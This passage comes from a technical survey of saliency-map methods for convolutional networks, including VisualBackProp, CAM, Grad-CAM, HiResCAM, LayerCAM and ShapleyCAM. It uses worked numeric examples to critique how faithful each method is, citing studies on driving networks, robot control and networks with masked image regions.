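If there were no biases, a pixel's contribution to the last convolutional layer would be its value times a sum over all paths, where each path counts as the product of its weights. With biases, the inputs of a unit have to share its loss. A unit with activation $a$ and loss $b$ received $a+b$, so the fraction $a/(a+b)$ of every incoming flow survives. The contribution of pixel $X$ with value $x$ is then

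$$\phi(X)=x\sum_{P}\prod_{e\in P}\frac{a_e}{a_e+b_e}\,w_e .$$

Here $P$ runs over the paths from the pixel to the last convolutional layer, $w_e$ is the weight of connection $e$, and $a_e$ and $b_e$ belong to the unit at the upper end of $e$.

In the small network, the upper active unit in the first layer receives 3 from the brightest pixel and 1 from the dimmer one, loses 1 and outputs 3. Three quarters of each flow therefore remains, which is 2.25 from the brightest pixel and 0.75 from the dimmer one. The lower active unit receives 3 from the brightest pixel alone, loses 1 and outputs 2. The second layer has weights of 1 and no losses, so the brightest pixel contributes 4.25 in total and the dimmer one 0.75. These add up to 5, the total activation of the last layer.

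The paper's Lemma 2, which introduces the correction for biases, contains a misprint. It defines $a_e$ as the activation of the unit at the lower end of the connection, but its own proof and Lemma 3 require the unit at the upper end. With the lower unit's activation, the two flows into the upper unit would become 3 × 3/4 and 1 × 1/4, which add up to 2.5 instead of 3, and the corrected network would no longer reproduce the original.

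The flow measure is LRP-0 in a different notation, except that it spreads each bias's share over the unit's other inputs and starts from all the activations in the last convolutional layer instead of one logit. It has the same weaknesses as LRP-0. Removing the brightest pixel lowers the total activation of the last layer by 5, and removing the dimmer one lowers it by 1, so $\phi$ is off by 0.75 and 0.25 if the reference is the effect of removal. A positive bias also fits the idea of a flow badly, because the unit gains something that no input supplied. Unit B, with inputs worth 3, a bias of 2 and a value of 5, would pass on five thirds of what it received.

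### What the algorithm computes

Theorem 1 in the paper states that VisualBackProp's scores have the form

$$\phi_{\mathrm{VBP}}(X)=c\,x\sum_P\prod_{e\in P}a_e ,$$

where $c$ is the same for all pixels. The sum runs over the same paths as before, but each connection now counts only as the activation at its upper end.

Averaging produces this sum because every filter takes input from all the feature maps of the layer below. Suppose two feature maps have the values 2 and 5 at one position, and the two maps above have 3 and 4. The four paths through these units have products of 6, 8, 15 and 20, which add up to 49. Adding within each layer first gives the same answer with a single multiplication, (2 + 5) × (3 + 4) = 49. Averages differ from sums only by a constant factor, which disappears when the finished map is scaled.

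The factor $x$ is harder to account for. The published steps multiply only by averaged feature maps, and the last enlargement already produces a grid of the image's size. An independent implementation for a steering network, *visual_back_prop.py*, likewise ends with an enlargement to 66 by 200 pixels and never multiplies by the image. The theorem therefore describes a slightly different map from the one people look at, and in the small network the difference is large:

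| | Brightest pixel | Dimmer pixel | Black pixel left of the brightest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm as published | 13 | 9 | 13 |
| With the factor $x$ of Theorem 1 | 39 | 9 | 0 |
| Flow contribution $\phi$ | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

Only the proportions within a row matter. The dimmer pixel has 69% of the highest score in the first row, 23% in the second and 18% in the third. Adding the multiplication would bring the map closer to $\phi$, but it would also set the score of every black pixel to zero, and a dark patch on the road can be evidence. Leaving it out is probably better for a driver's display, though the theorem then no longer applies as written.

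In another departure, the same implementation standardises the deepest grid before the first multiplication, which makes below-average positions negative. After the final scaling, a pixel with no influence can therefore appear mid-grey instead of black.

### The cost of leaving out the weights

Multiplying each activation in the theorem by $w/(a+b)$ turns the method's sum into $\phi$. *VisualBackProp* argues that this correction matters little when the kernels are small, because small kernels leave few paths. The paper gives no bound for this argument, and the argument applies poorly to the paper's own driving network.

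That network has ten convolutional layers with three-by-three kernels and between 32 and 128 feature maps each. A unit in the last layer takes input from a three-by-three patch in each of 128 feature maps, or 1,152 units. Each of those takes input from 864 units in the layer below, and so on down to the greyscale image. The 2,176 units of the last layer therefore have about 9 × 10²⁸ paths to the image in total. The layer sizes imply an image of 80,000 pixels (the text gives a slightly taller one), so an average pixel has about 10²⁴ paths to the last layer. Inactive units block many of them. If half the units in every layer were inactive at random, about one path in a thousand would remain, or about 10²¹ per pixel.

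Shrinking the kernels would not help much either. Even with single-pixel kernels, every pixel the network read would have about 10¹⁸ paths, because each unit feeds all the feature maps in the next layer.

The number of paths is the wrong thing to count in any case. Take a single unit

$$h=0.1\,X_1+2\,X_2$$

with both pixels at 1 and no bias. Each pixel has one path. Their contributions are 0.1 and 2, and since the function is linear, these are also the removal effects and the Shapley values. VisualBackProp gives both pixels 2.1, the value of $h$. It makes them equal although one contributes twenty times as much as the other, and it does so with the smallest kernel that can contain two pixels.

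Negative weights cause a worse error. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(2X_1-X_2)$ at the same pixel values, the contributions are 2 and −1, but both pixels score 1. Since activations after a ReLU are never negative, the method cannot show that a pixel lowers the output.

Having many paths might even reduce the error, because differences between weights partly average out. This would require most of the weights to be positive, because with mixed signs the terms in $\phi$ cancel while the terms in VisualBackProp's sum all add up. The paper suggests that $\phi$ may be a nearly monotonic function of the method's score, which would at least preserve the ranking of the pixels. The unit $h$ is a counterexample to the general claim, since one score there corresponds to two very different contributions, but the claim could still nearly hold for trained networks.

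VisualBackProp shares the scaling problem of Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation. If a filter's activations grow a hundredfold and its outgoing weights shrink to match, the network's outputs and $\phi$ stay the same, but the filter dominates its layer's average. If that filter responds to the sky, the saliency map highlights the sky. In the driving network, batch normalisation directly follows each convolutional layer's ReLU and rescales every feature map, so the size of a filter's activations doesn't affect later layers. VisualBackProp averages the maps before that rescaling. Dividing each feature map by its typical size over the training images before averaging would fix this with little extra computation.

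All of these errors are avoidable, since a single backward pass with the weights computes $\phi$ exactly. The paper reports that experiments showed no difference between its method and a slower, exact variant, but it presents maps only from the faster one.

### One map for every output

The backward pass begins at the last convolutional layer, so the head has no influence on the map. VisualBackProp would produce the same map if the small network's head weights were changed from 2, −1, 1 and −1 to −2, 1, −1 and 1, even though the logit would fall from 7 to −9. The map would also stay the same if all the head weights were zero, which would make the logit −1 for every image.

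VisualBackProp produces the same map for every output of a network. This gave its developers little reason to worry when they worked on a steering network, which has only one output. Even there, the map cannot show whether an object pushes the car left or right. The paper also applies the method to a network that sorts traffic signs into 43 categories, where the map for "stop" is the same as the maps for the other 42.

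Two groups working on robots have tried to include the head in the method. Kobayashi and Enomoto (2021), in *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset*, trained a network to drive an electric wheelchair around a course with a stop sign. Its head has three fully connected layers, which the original method ignores. They extended the backward pass through these layers by setting the largest 10% of the weights to 1 and the rest to 0. On one image of the wheelchair at the stop sign, this narrowed the highlighting on a shelf from the whole shelf to its upper right, where there were brightly coloured objects. The extended pass depends on the head only through which weights are large. The only check was whether the highlighted regions looked like what a driver would attend to.

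They also scaled each layer's grid to the range from 0 to 1 before multiplying, because the original maps looked like a blur over the whole image, which they attribute to a few extremely large activations. That explanation is incomplete, because the final map is scaled anyway, so dividing a whole grid by a constant cannot change it. The visible improvement must come from subtracting each grid's minimum, which removes a uniform background. This is still useful, because an average over many filters is rarely zero anywhere.

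Maruyama, Fukui and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Explanation of Deep Q-Network for Robot Navigation by Fine-tuning Attention Branch*, used a different method for a robot that chooses between moving forward, turning left and turning right. They class VisualBackProp among the methods that use a network's internal responses, and they wanted maps that correspond to the chosen action. They froze the trained network, attached a new branch to its convolutional layers and trained the branch to predict the network's action. The map comes from this branch and depends on the action, but it explains a second model, which might reach the same action from different cues.

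### The driving experiments

The original evidence comes from public road recordings released by Udacity, an online education company. *VisualBackProp* used greyscale images from the centre camera, taken while the car was moving faster than five metres per second. Two networks with different fields of view were trained to predict the steering-wheel angle on 190,000 images and tested on another 20,000.

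As training progresses, the highlighted areas in the maps gradually settle on the lane markings. On the test images, the maps highlight markings between shadows, and when the left marking disappears from one frame to the next, the highlight moves to the right one. Horizontal lines across the road are not highlighted. The network with the taller field of view sometimes highlights other cars instead of the markings. In one sharp turn, its prediction was off by almost 21 degrees, and the map showed only a poor visual cue.

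These examples suggest that the map can help an engineer notice that something is wrong. They are much weaker evidence that the map is accurate, because nobody knows independently which parts of the image the networks used. A network that responds strongly to all long diagonal edges, but uses only one of them to steer, would produce much the same maps.

The paper's other argument is that its maps look very similar to those of LRP, which took 24.6 milliseconds per image compared with 2.0 for VisualBackProp. The comparison is by eye, and the choice of rule makes a resemblance more likely. The LRP maps use LRP-ε with ε = 100. When ε is far larger than the weighted sums in the network, the denominator is nearly the same for every unit, and the score of a pixel becomes approximately proportional to

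$$x\sum_P\prod_{e\in P}a_e\,w_e ,$$

where the paths now continue through the head to the output, and the activation of the output is the same factor for every pixel. This is the sum from Theorem 1 with the weights put back. Batch normalisation keeps the inputs to each convolution small, so the approximation probably holds reasonably well in these networks. The comparison LRP map therefore multiplies activations along paths much as VisualBackProp does, and some of the similarity comes from that shared form. A smaller ε would have been a more demanding comparison.

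The paper gives steering errors and running times but no numerical measure of a map's accuracy. Correlating the scores with $\phi$ on a few hundred images would have been easy and would have tested the theory directly.

Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) did test whether the highlighted regions control the steering, in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*. They used PilotNet, NVIDIA's steering network, which has five convolutional and three fully connected layers and outputs the inverse of the turning radius, so zero means straight ahead. They selected all pixels with a score above a threshold, enlarged the selected regions by 30 pixels, and shifted them sideways while the rest of the image stayed in place. They then shifted only the rest, and finally the whole image, and recorded the median change in steering over 200 images.

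Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. Because the test changes the input and reruns the network, it is far better evidence than a resemblance to LRP. It also supports, as a group, some of the less obvious highlights, such as parked cars and grass at the edge of a road without lane markings.

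The enlargement makes the result less impressive. Bojarski and colleagues chose the 30-pixel margin by experiment, to allow for the wide patches that deep units cover, and they do not report how much of the image the enlarged regions filled. If they used the independent implementation's image size of 66 by 200 pixels, a single highlighted pixel would grow into a patch up to 61 pixels across, almost the full height of the image. A region that large would contain most of the road wherever its centre was. Shifting equally large regions chosen at random or by a simple edge detector would have shown how much the map contributed. The test also treats all pixels above the threshold alike, so it supports the location of the highlights but not the individual scores.

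### Recent use in robot control

Researchers still use VisualBackProp on steering networks. In *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, Farsang and Grosu (2026) compared several kinds of recurrent network, which keep a memory of earlier frames, on a lane-keeping task. Each model used a convolutional network to extract features from the camera image and passed them to 19 recurrent neurons, which computed the steering angle. They drew VisualBackProp maps for 1,600 summer and 1,600 winter images, with and without added noise, and measured how similar the clean and noisy maps were. Noise changed the maps least for one biologically inspired family, which they interpret as more robust attention.

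The recurrent neurons come after the last convolutional layer, so VisualBackProp doesn't use them. Any difference between the maps must come from the convolutional layers, which may have learned different filters because they were attached to different recurrent networks. These differences don't measure what the recurrent neurons attend to. Stability is also separate from accuracy, since a map that was the same for every image would get a perfect similarity score.

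Some robotics papers use only the method's starting point. *Revisiting Distribution Matching for State-to-Vision Policy Distillation in Laparoscopic Robotic Manipulation* (2026) displays the output of the last of three convolutional layers in a network that controls a surgical robot. Strong activations follow the gripper and the target object as they move, while activations in the background stay weak. The features therefore track the objects a controller would need to track, but activations alone don't show whether the three fully connected layers use those features.

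Matching human expectations is a poor test of a saliency map. *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026) compared saliency maps for robot policies on an object-handover task, using a different kind of map from VisualBackProp. The maps for the policy without memory made the most sense to a person. The maps for two policies that used earlier frames often highlighted seemingly trivial things, but those policies coped better with changes in the background.

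VisualBackProp can also shape a network during training, because gradients can pass through its averaging, enlarging and multiplying steps. Bisla and Choromanska (2018), in *VisualBackProp for learning using privileged information with CNNs*, built the method into a residual network, treating each residual block as one layer, and added a penalty for highlights outside the labelled object. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, mean average precision, a measure of classification quality, rose from 0.858 to 0.882. On ImageNet, where objects were marked only with boxes instead of outlines, it rose from 0.260 to 0.287. A stricter version, which also required the map to fill the object, gained only 0.005 on PASCAL VOC and lowered the ImageNet result to 0.248.

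The gains from the milder penalty suggest that suppressing activity outside the object changes what the network learns. But a map from a network trained this way is no longer independent evidence that the network relies on the object, because training rewarded the map for concentrating on the object. A removal test on the background would be a better check.

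## Class activation maps: stopping at the last convolutional layer

VisualBackProp starts at the last convolutional layer and leaves out the head, whereas class activation maps trace the logit back through the head and stop at that layer. The resulting grid is then stretched over the image. This avoids tracing back through the earlier layers, where many of the errors described in previous sections build up, but the map has scores for perhaps 14 × 14 positions instead of 224 × 224 pixels.

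### CAM and the exact split of a logit

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks with a particular head. Global average pooling first replaces each feature map with the average of its values, and one linear layer then computes the logits from these averages. Let $A^k_p$ be the value of feature map $k$ at position $p$, $Z$ the number of positions, and $w^c_k$ the weight of the $k$-th average for class $c$. Swapping the order of two sums gives

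$$S_c=b_c+\sum_k w^c_k\,\frac1Z\sum_p A^k_p=b_c+\frac1Z\sum_p M_c(p),\qquad M_c(p)=\sum_k w^c_k A^k_p.$$

The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map. Here is an example with two feature maps of four positions each, head weights of 3 and −1, and no bias:

```
feature map 1    feature map 2    map for the class

4 0              0 2              12 -2
2 2              0 2               6  4
```

The two averages are 2 and 1, so the logit is 3×2 − 1×1 = 5. The four scores add up to 20, and dividing by the number of positions gives 5 again. The top left position contributes 3 of the 5, and the top right position lowers the logit by 0.5.

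Because the head is linear, a position's contribution to the logit equals its Shapley value, its integrated gradient from a zero baseline, and the drop in the logit when the position is set to zero. These contributions sum to the logit minus the bias, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero because it hardly affected accuracy.

Zhou et al. rebuilt AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet to end in global average pooling and a single linear layer, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points. Many later networks, including ResNets and DenseNets, already end this way. To locate objects, they kept the positions above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. The error on the 2014 ImageNet localisation test was 42.9%, or 37.1% after some tuning of which boxes to submit. By comparison, gradient maps had an error of 46.4%, and an AlexNet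 trained on location labels had an error of 34.2%.

### From positions to pixels

The split is exact for positions in the feature maps, but each position depends on a whole patch of the image. In VGG-16, each position in the 14 × 14 grid covers 16 × 16 pixels when the map is laid over the image. Because of the network's filters and pooling steps, that position receives input from up to 196 × 196 pixels, an area about 150 times as large.

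The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the step from positions to pixels "a huge leap of trust", and justifies it on the grounds that convolutional networks keep information roughly in place. This is partly right, since pixels near the centre of a patch reach the position by many more paths than pixels at its edge. But training can still produce a filter that responds mainly to something near the edge. Information is lost even when the patch is tiny. In the small network from the first section, the feature-map position with the value 3 draws on both lit pixels, and a single score cannot show that the brighter one contributed more.

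Stretching the grid adds another distortion. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, fills the space between positions with intermediate values that the network never computed. With cells of 16 pixels, a single nonzero position becomes a smooth blob about 32 pixels across, whether it depended on five pixels or on its whole patch. Printing the grid as plain squares beside the smoothed version helps.

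A network with fewer pooling steps gives a finer grid. Zhou and colleagues removed the last layers of GoogLeNet, which raised the resolution of its final feature maps from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14. Localisation error on the validation images fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, but classification error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%. They credit the finer grid for the better localisation, which is plausible, but they had also added a convolutional layer and trained the network further.

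### What goes wrong when gradients are averaged

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, in *Grad-CAM*, extended the method to any head by using derivatives in place of the head weights. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives over each feature map, multiplies the map by that average, adds the results and discards negative scores:

$$\alpha^c_k=\frac1Z\sum_p\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_p},\qquad M(p)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha^c_kA^k_p\Bigr).$$

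Grad-CAM applies a final ReLU to show only the evidence in favour of the class. "Grad-CAM" describes the weight $\alpha^c_k$ as a "partial linearization" of the layers above. If the head has global average pooling, the derivative is $w^c_k/Z$ at every position, so averaging does not change it, and Grad-CAM gives the CAM map up to a constant factor, with negative scores set to zero.

Other heads can treat the positions of one feature map differently. Suppose a feature map has two positions with the values (1, 1), and the head multiplies them by 3 and −1, giving a logit of 2. The average derivative is 1, so Grad-CAM returns (1, 1). But setting the first value to zero would lower the logit by 3, while setting the second to zero would raise it by 1. The Grad-CAM scores add up to the logit, so checking their sum would not reveal the error.

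HiResCAM, from Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, omits the averaging and multiplies each value by its own derivative:

$$M(p)=\sum_k\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_p}\,A^k_p.$$

It returns (3, −1) for the same example. Many implementations also apply a ReLU at the end, which would turn this into (3, 0).

In the small network, averaging the derivatives distorts the relative scores. At the 4 × 4 feature map, the two active positions have values of 3 and 2 and derivatives of 2 and 1. In each of the two right-hand pooling blocks, one position has a value of zero and a derivative of −1. HiResCAM multiplies each value by its own derivative, so the active positions score 6 and 2, which add up to the logit of 7 with the head's bias of −1. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives over all sixteen positions and multiplies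 every value by the result, 1/16. It therefore gives the second active position 67% of the highest score, while HiResCAM gives it 33%.

If the head's two right-hand weights are −2 instead of −1, the logit is still 7 and the HiResCAM map is unchanged, because those weights multiply only zeros here. But Grad-CAM's weight becomes −1/16, so every score becomes negative or zero and the ReLU leaves a blank map. This happens because Grad-CAM's average counts the derivatives at empty positions as much as those at active ones.

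Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact when it is applied at the last convolutional layer and the head is a single fully connected layer. The logit is then $w\cdot A+b$, where $A$ is the list of all feature-map values. The derivative of the logit with respect to each value is that value's weight, so the products in the HiResCAM formula are the terms that the network adds up. If the head uses average pooling, all three methods produce the same map.

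Draelos and Carin acknowledge that there is no such guarantee for a head with several layers. HiResCAM is Gradient×Input applied to the feature maps and fails in the same ways, including producing a blank map when the head saturates. For sensitive applications, they recommend a network for which one of the exact methods is available.

To see how much the averaging matters in trained networks, they fine-tuned variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without average pooling on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. The proof shows that the HiResCAM map is correct for these networks, so its error is zero by definition. Grad-CAM's mean distance from that map ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. On maps scaled from 0 to 1, a distance of 3 is equivalent to about nine positions scoring 1 instead of 0.

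People still tend to find the Grad-CAM maps more convincing. Crowd workers compared the two maps for 250 image-class pairs, without knowing which was which. For most of the 20 classes, they judged the Grad-CAM highlight larger, rounder and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's highlights also overlapped slightly more with hand-drawn object outlines, at 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet variant and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet variant. Draelos and Carin suspect that Grad-CAM spreads the highlight beyond what the network used, and so happens to cover more of the object.

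This tendency makes Grad-CAM useful for locating objects. Selvaraju and colleagues ran it on an unmodified VGG-16 and got a localisation error of 56.5% for the top prediction, against 57.2% for CAM on the rebuilt network. The same tendency is a defect when the map is meant to explain a prediction. In chest scans that Draelos and Carin show, Grad-CAM highlights the heart and the body wall for two lung findings, while HiResCAM highlights the lungs.

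### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

In those measurements, HiResCAM was evaluated against itself. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) avoided this in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* by building networks for which the correct score of one part of the image is known to be zero.

Their theorem concerns an untrained network with one convolutional layer of $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling and a single linear layer. They set all head weights for the lower half of the pooled feature maps to zero, so the logit cannot depend on anything there. The filters and the remaining head weights are random, with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. Let the feature maps have $h\times w$ positions before pooling and $h'\times w'$ after it, and let $m$ be the patch of pixels under position $p$. If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score satisfies

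$$\mathbb E[M(p)]\ \ge\ \frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert_2.$$

The bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black and is the same for both halves of the image. Grad-CAM computes one weight per feature map from the half that the head uses, then applies it to the other half as well.

With random head weights, a position's score before the final ReLU is as likely to be negative as positive and averages zero. The expected score after the ReLU is positive only because the ReLU removes the negative values. The correct score in the lower half is always zero, so any positive score there is still an error.

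In the second part of the study, Taimeskhanov and colleagues removed the last pooling step from VGG-16, permanently blocked the connections from the bottom nine rows of the 14 × 14 grid to the head, and trained the network on ImageNet. The top five rows still depend on large patches of the image, so only the lowest 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, have no influence on the output. The network still reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the block.

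They then made two sets of 100 images, each image with one animal in the usable part and another of the same kind in this dead zone. One set combines pairs of ImageNet photographs, and the other comes from an image generator. For each saliency map, they divided the size of the scores in the dead zone (the square root of the sum of their squares) by the size of all the scores. A map with the same score everywhere would get 49%.

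| Method | Combined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGradCAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

Every method except HiResCAM multiplies a whole feature map by one weight. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM compute that weight by rerunning the network instead of using derivatives, and they do only slightly better than Grad-CAM. A more accurate weight therefore doesn't solve the problem, because no single weight can be right for both the used and unused parts of a feature map.

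HiResCAM assigns zero to the dead zone because the derivative is zero at every blocked position. Any method that multiplies by the local derivative would do the same. This network has three fully connected layers, so Draelos and Carin's proof does not cover it, and the zeros in the dead zone are no evidence that the scores higher up are accurate.

HiResCAM also makes the opposite error here. Its stretched map is zero over the bottom 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image has no influence on the logit. Pixels in the remaining 37% can change it, but the map leaves them blank because their influence passes through positions further up.

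Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend the single linear layer in their theorem by noting that this design has dominated since ResNet. But a standard ResNet also has global average pooling, which weights every position of a feature map equally. Its head therefore cannot mask out one part of the image, and Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer equals CAM. The theorem is a strong reason to avoid Grad-CAM for networks like VGG-16, and for any network if the map comes from an earlier layer.

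### Earlier layers and finer maps

According to *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), the shallower layers of a typical network have finer grids than the deep layers (56 × 56 compared with 7 × 7 or 14 × 14), but their maps are often noisy and less specific to the class. Selvaraju and colleagues had already found that Grad-CAM on ResNets became much worse at telling classes apart as they moved to earlier layers.

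Averaging the derivatives over each feature map explains much of the decline. Even with global average pooling in the head, the derivatives are equal across a feature map only at the layer that feeds the pooling. In earlier layers, the derivative at each position depends on which later ReLUs are active. Early filters also respond to simple patterns that occur all over a photograph. For example, a vertical-edge filter might raise the "zebra" logit where it responds to a zebra's stripes and lower that logit where it responds to a fence in the background.

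Suppose such a feature map has the value 1 at four positions, with derivatives of 4, −2, −1 and −1. The average derivative is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the feature map zero weight, although the first position is strong evidence for the class. If the first derivative were 5, the average would be 0.25 and Grad-CAM would highlight the zebra and the fence equally. Filters in the last layer respond to more specific things, such as parts of an animal, whose effect on the logit is less likely to change sign from one position to another.

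HiResCAM avoids the averaging, but its scores become less reliable at earlier layers. Draelos and Carin note that HiResCAM applied to the image itself is Gradient×Input, so moving it toward the input adds detail but gradually brings back the noise and bias errors of Gradient×Input. In the small network, where the logit is 7, the HiResCAM scores add up to 8 at the feature map and 11 at the pixels.

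Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, wanted maps that were usable at several depths, so that they could merge the coarse location from deep layers with the detail from shallow ones. LayerCAM keeps a separate weight for each position but sets negative derivatives to zero:

$$M(p)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_p}\Bigr)A^k_p\Bigr).$$

In the zebra example, this gives 4 at the first position and zero at the other three. The fence disappears, which is what someone locating zebras would want. The drawback is similar to that of the z+ rule. If two feature maps both have the value 1 at some position, with derivatives of 2 and −2, their effects cancel and HiResCAM gives a score of 0, but LayerCAM gives 2. LayerCAM's scores therefore don't add up to the logit even when the head is linear, and they can mark a position whose removal would not change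 the logit.

LayerCAM maps from shallow layers are also patchy, with discontinuous highlights and several separate peaks inside one object (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025). Cai and Abhayaratne's alternative, *Region-CAM*, sums the positive derivatives from several layers and averages them over regions of similar appearance. Its top-1 localisation accuracy on ImageNet is 51.7%, 4.5 percentage points higher than LayerCAM's. Averaging treats all parts of a region as equally important, which is sensible for finding an object's outline but hides which part of the object the network used.

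Using one weight per feature map can still be useful at shallow layers. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) reports that a modified Grad-CAM can extract information about the object there if it first reduces the noise. It also describes Relevance-CAM, which takes its weights from layer-wise relevance propagation to reduce the effect of shattered gradients. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues warn in *CAMERAS* that attempts to fix the coarse resolution can produce maps that fail basic sanity checks, so a sharper map alone is not a reason to prefer a method.

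The phrase "last convolutional layer" is ambiguous, so anyone publishing a map should name the exact layer. In most networks, a normalisation step and a ReLU come between the last convolution and the pooling, and in a ResNet the skip connection also joins there. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, compared maps taken just before the pooling with maps taken at the raw output of the last convolution, using a combined quality score from 0 to 100. On ResNet-18, Grad-CAM and XGradCAM, a variant that weights each derivative by the activation at its position, are identical just before the pooling and score 77.1. At the raw output, Grad-CAM scores 76.9 and XGradCAM only 62.4, probably because XGradCAM divides by the average of each feature map, which can be close to zero before the ReLU has removed the negative values.

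### Class activation maps as approximate Shapley values

Cai also gives these methods a common interpretation, in which the players in the game are the positions of the grid instead of the pixels. Removing a player means setting every feature map to zero at that position, and the payoff is the network's output. Computing exact Shapley values would require running the head on every possible set of positions, so Cai approximates the payoff with a Taylor expansion around the actual feature maps.

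A first-order expansion is linear, so each position's Shapley value is simply its own term:

$$\phi_p\approx\sum_k\frac{\partial U}{\partial A^k_p}\,A^k_p.$$

This formula is HiResCAM, where $U$ is the output being explained. Grad-CAM replaces the derivatives with their average and generally loses the connection to Shapley values. Cai argues for averaging because derivatives can be noisy, while the feature maps keep the spatial structure of the image. This is a reason to expect smoother maps, but the two-position example shows that the smoother map can also have the wrong sign.

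A second-order expansion includes the curvature of the output. Let $A$ be the list of all feature-map values and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. The Shapley values become

$$\phi_p\approx\sum_k\Bigl[\frac{\partial U}{\partial A^k_p}-\tfrac12\,(HA)^k_p\Bigr]A^k_p.$$

This version corresponds to HiResCAM, and Cai calls it ShapleyCAM-H. Plain ShapleyCAM averages the bracketed term over each feature map, as Grad-CAM does with the derivatives. Neither method requires computing the full matrix. They use only its product with $A$, which takes one additional backward pass.

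The correction works well for smooth interactions. If the output is the product $a_1a_2$ and both values are 1, the first-order scores are 1 and 1, which add up to twice the correct total. The curvature term subtracts 0.5 from each, leaving the exact Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5. The correction does nothing for the threshold function $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1+a_2-1)$, whose Shapley values are also 0.5 and 0.5. This function is linear on each side of its bend, so its second derivatives there are zero and the scores are 1 and 1 with or without the correction.

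The logit of a ReLU network consists entirely of such straight pieces, so if $U$ is the logit, the correction is zero and ShapleyCAM reduces to Grad-CAM. In Cai's experiments, the correction has some effect because $U$ is the logit plus the logarithm of the class's probability, and the softmax that computes probabilities is curved. For ReLU networks, the correction thus accounts for the curvature of the softmax but does not account for the switching of ReLUs, which caused most of the errors in earlier sections.

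This probably explains why the gains are so small. Cai tested twelve networks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The combined quality score is higher for maps that preserve the class's probability when used to mask the image, stay stable and highlight little. With maps from just before the pooling, ShapleyCAM scored highest on seven of the eight convolutional networks, but it beat Grad-CAM by only 0.06 to 0.15 points. Random weights scored between 45 and 51, compared with 76 to 81 for Grad-CAM on those seven networks. Results on the four transformers were mixed.

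None of the six measures in the study compares the scores with Shapley values. For a grid of 14 × 14 positions, one could estimate these values by inserting positions in random order and rerunning only the head, which takes much less computation than rerunning the whole network. This would directly test the approximation for heads with several layers. For a head with a single linear layer and the logit as the payoff, HiResCAM already gives the exact values.

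The choice of output may matter more than the second-order term. Cai proves that if $E_c$ is the Grad-CAM or HiResCAM map for the logit of class $c$, before the final ReLU, and $p_c$ is the probability of that class, then the map for the probability is

$$E_c^{\text{prob}}=p_c\sum_{k\ne c}p_k\,(E_c-E_k).$$

The map for the probability is therefore a weighted sum of differences between the class's map and the maps of the other classes. In a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, the Grad-CAM map for the logit of "tiger cat" also highlights the dog, but the map for the probability does not. However, the probability map vanishes when the predicted probability is very close to 1, as with an axolotl that ResNet-18 recognised with a probability above $1-10^{-15}$. Adding the logit to the logarithm of the probability prevents this.

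In a network with average pooling, the map splits the logit exactly across locations, so a highlighted dog did raise the logit for "tiger cat", even though Cai calls that highlight incorrect. The dog may have raised the logit for "boxer" even more, which would make "tiger cat" less probable.

The logit also contains an arbitrary part. In the example with two feature maps at the start of this section, subtracting 3 from the first head weight of every class lowers all the logits by 6. The probabilities stay the same, but the class's map changes from 12, −2, 6 and 4 to 0, −2, 0 and −2, which has no positive scores. The difference between two classes' maps does not change. The top class's map minus the runner-up's, taken before any ReLU or scaling, is therefore the map to use for explaining why the network chose one over the other.

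## Cost compared with perturbation methods

Every layer-wise map described so far takes only a few passes through the network. Perturbation methods take hundreds or thousands, because each pass tests only one change to the image. But they measure changes in the output directly, so they avoid the errors that occur when a local slope no longer applies because a ReLU has switched on or off.

### The cost of a layer-wise map

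In the forward pass, a convolution multiplies its weights by the input at every position of the filter. The backward pass multiplies the same weights by the derivatives at the same positions, so it takes about as many multiplications. During training, the backward pass takes more because it also computes a derivative for every weight. Gradient×Input doesn't need those derivatives, so it takes about as much computation as two forward passes. A larger image increases the computation in each pass but not the number of passes.

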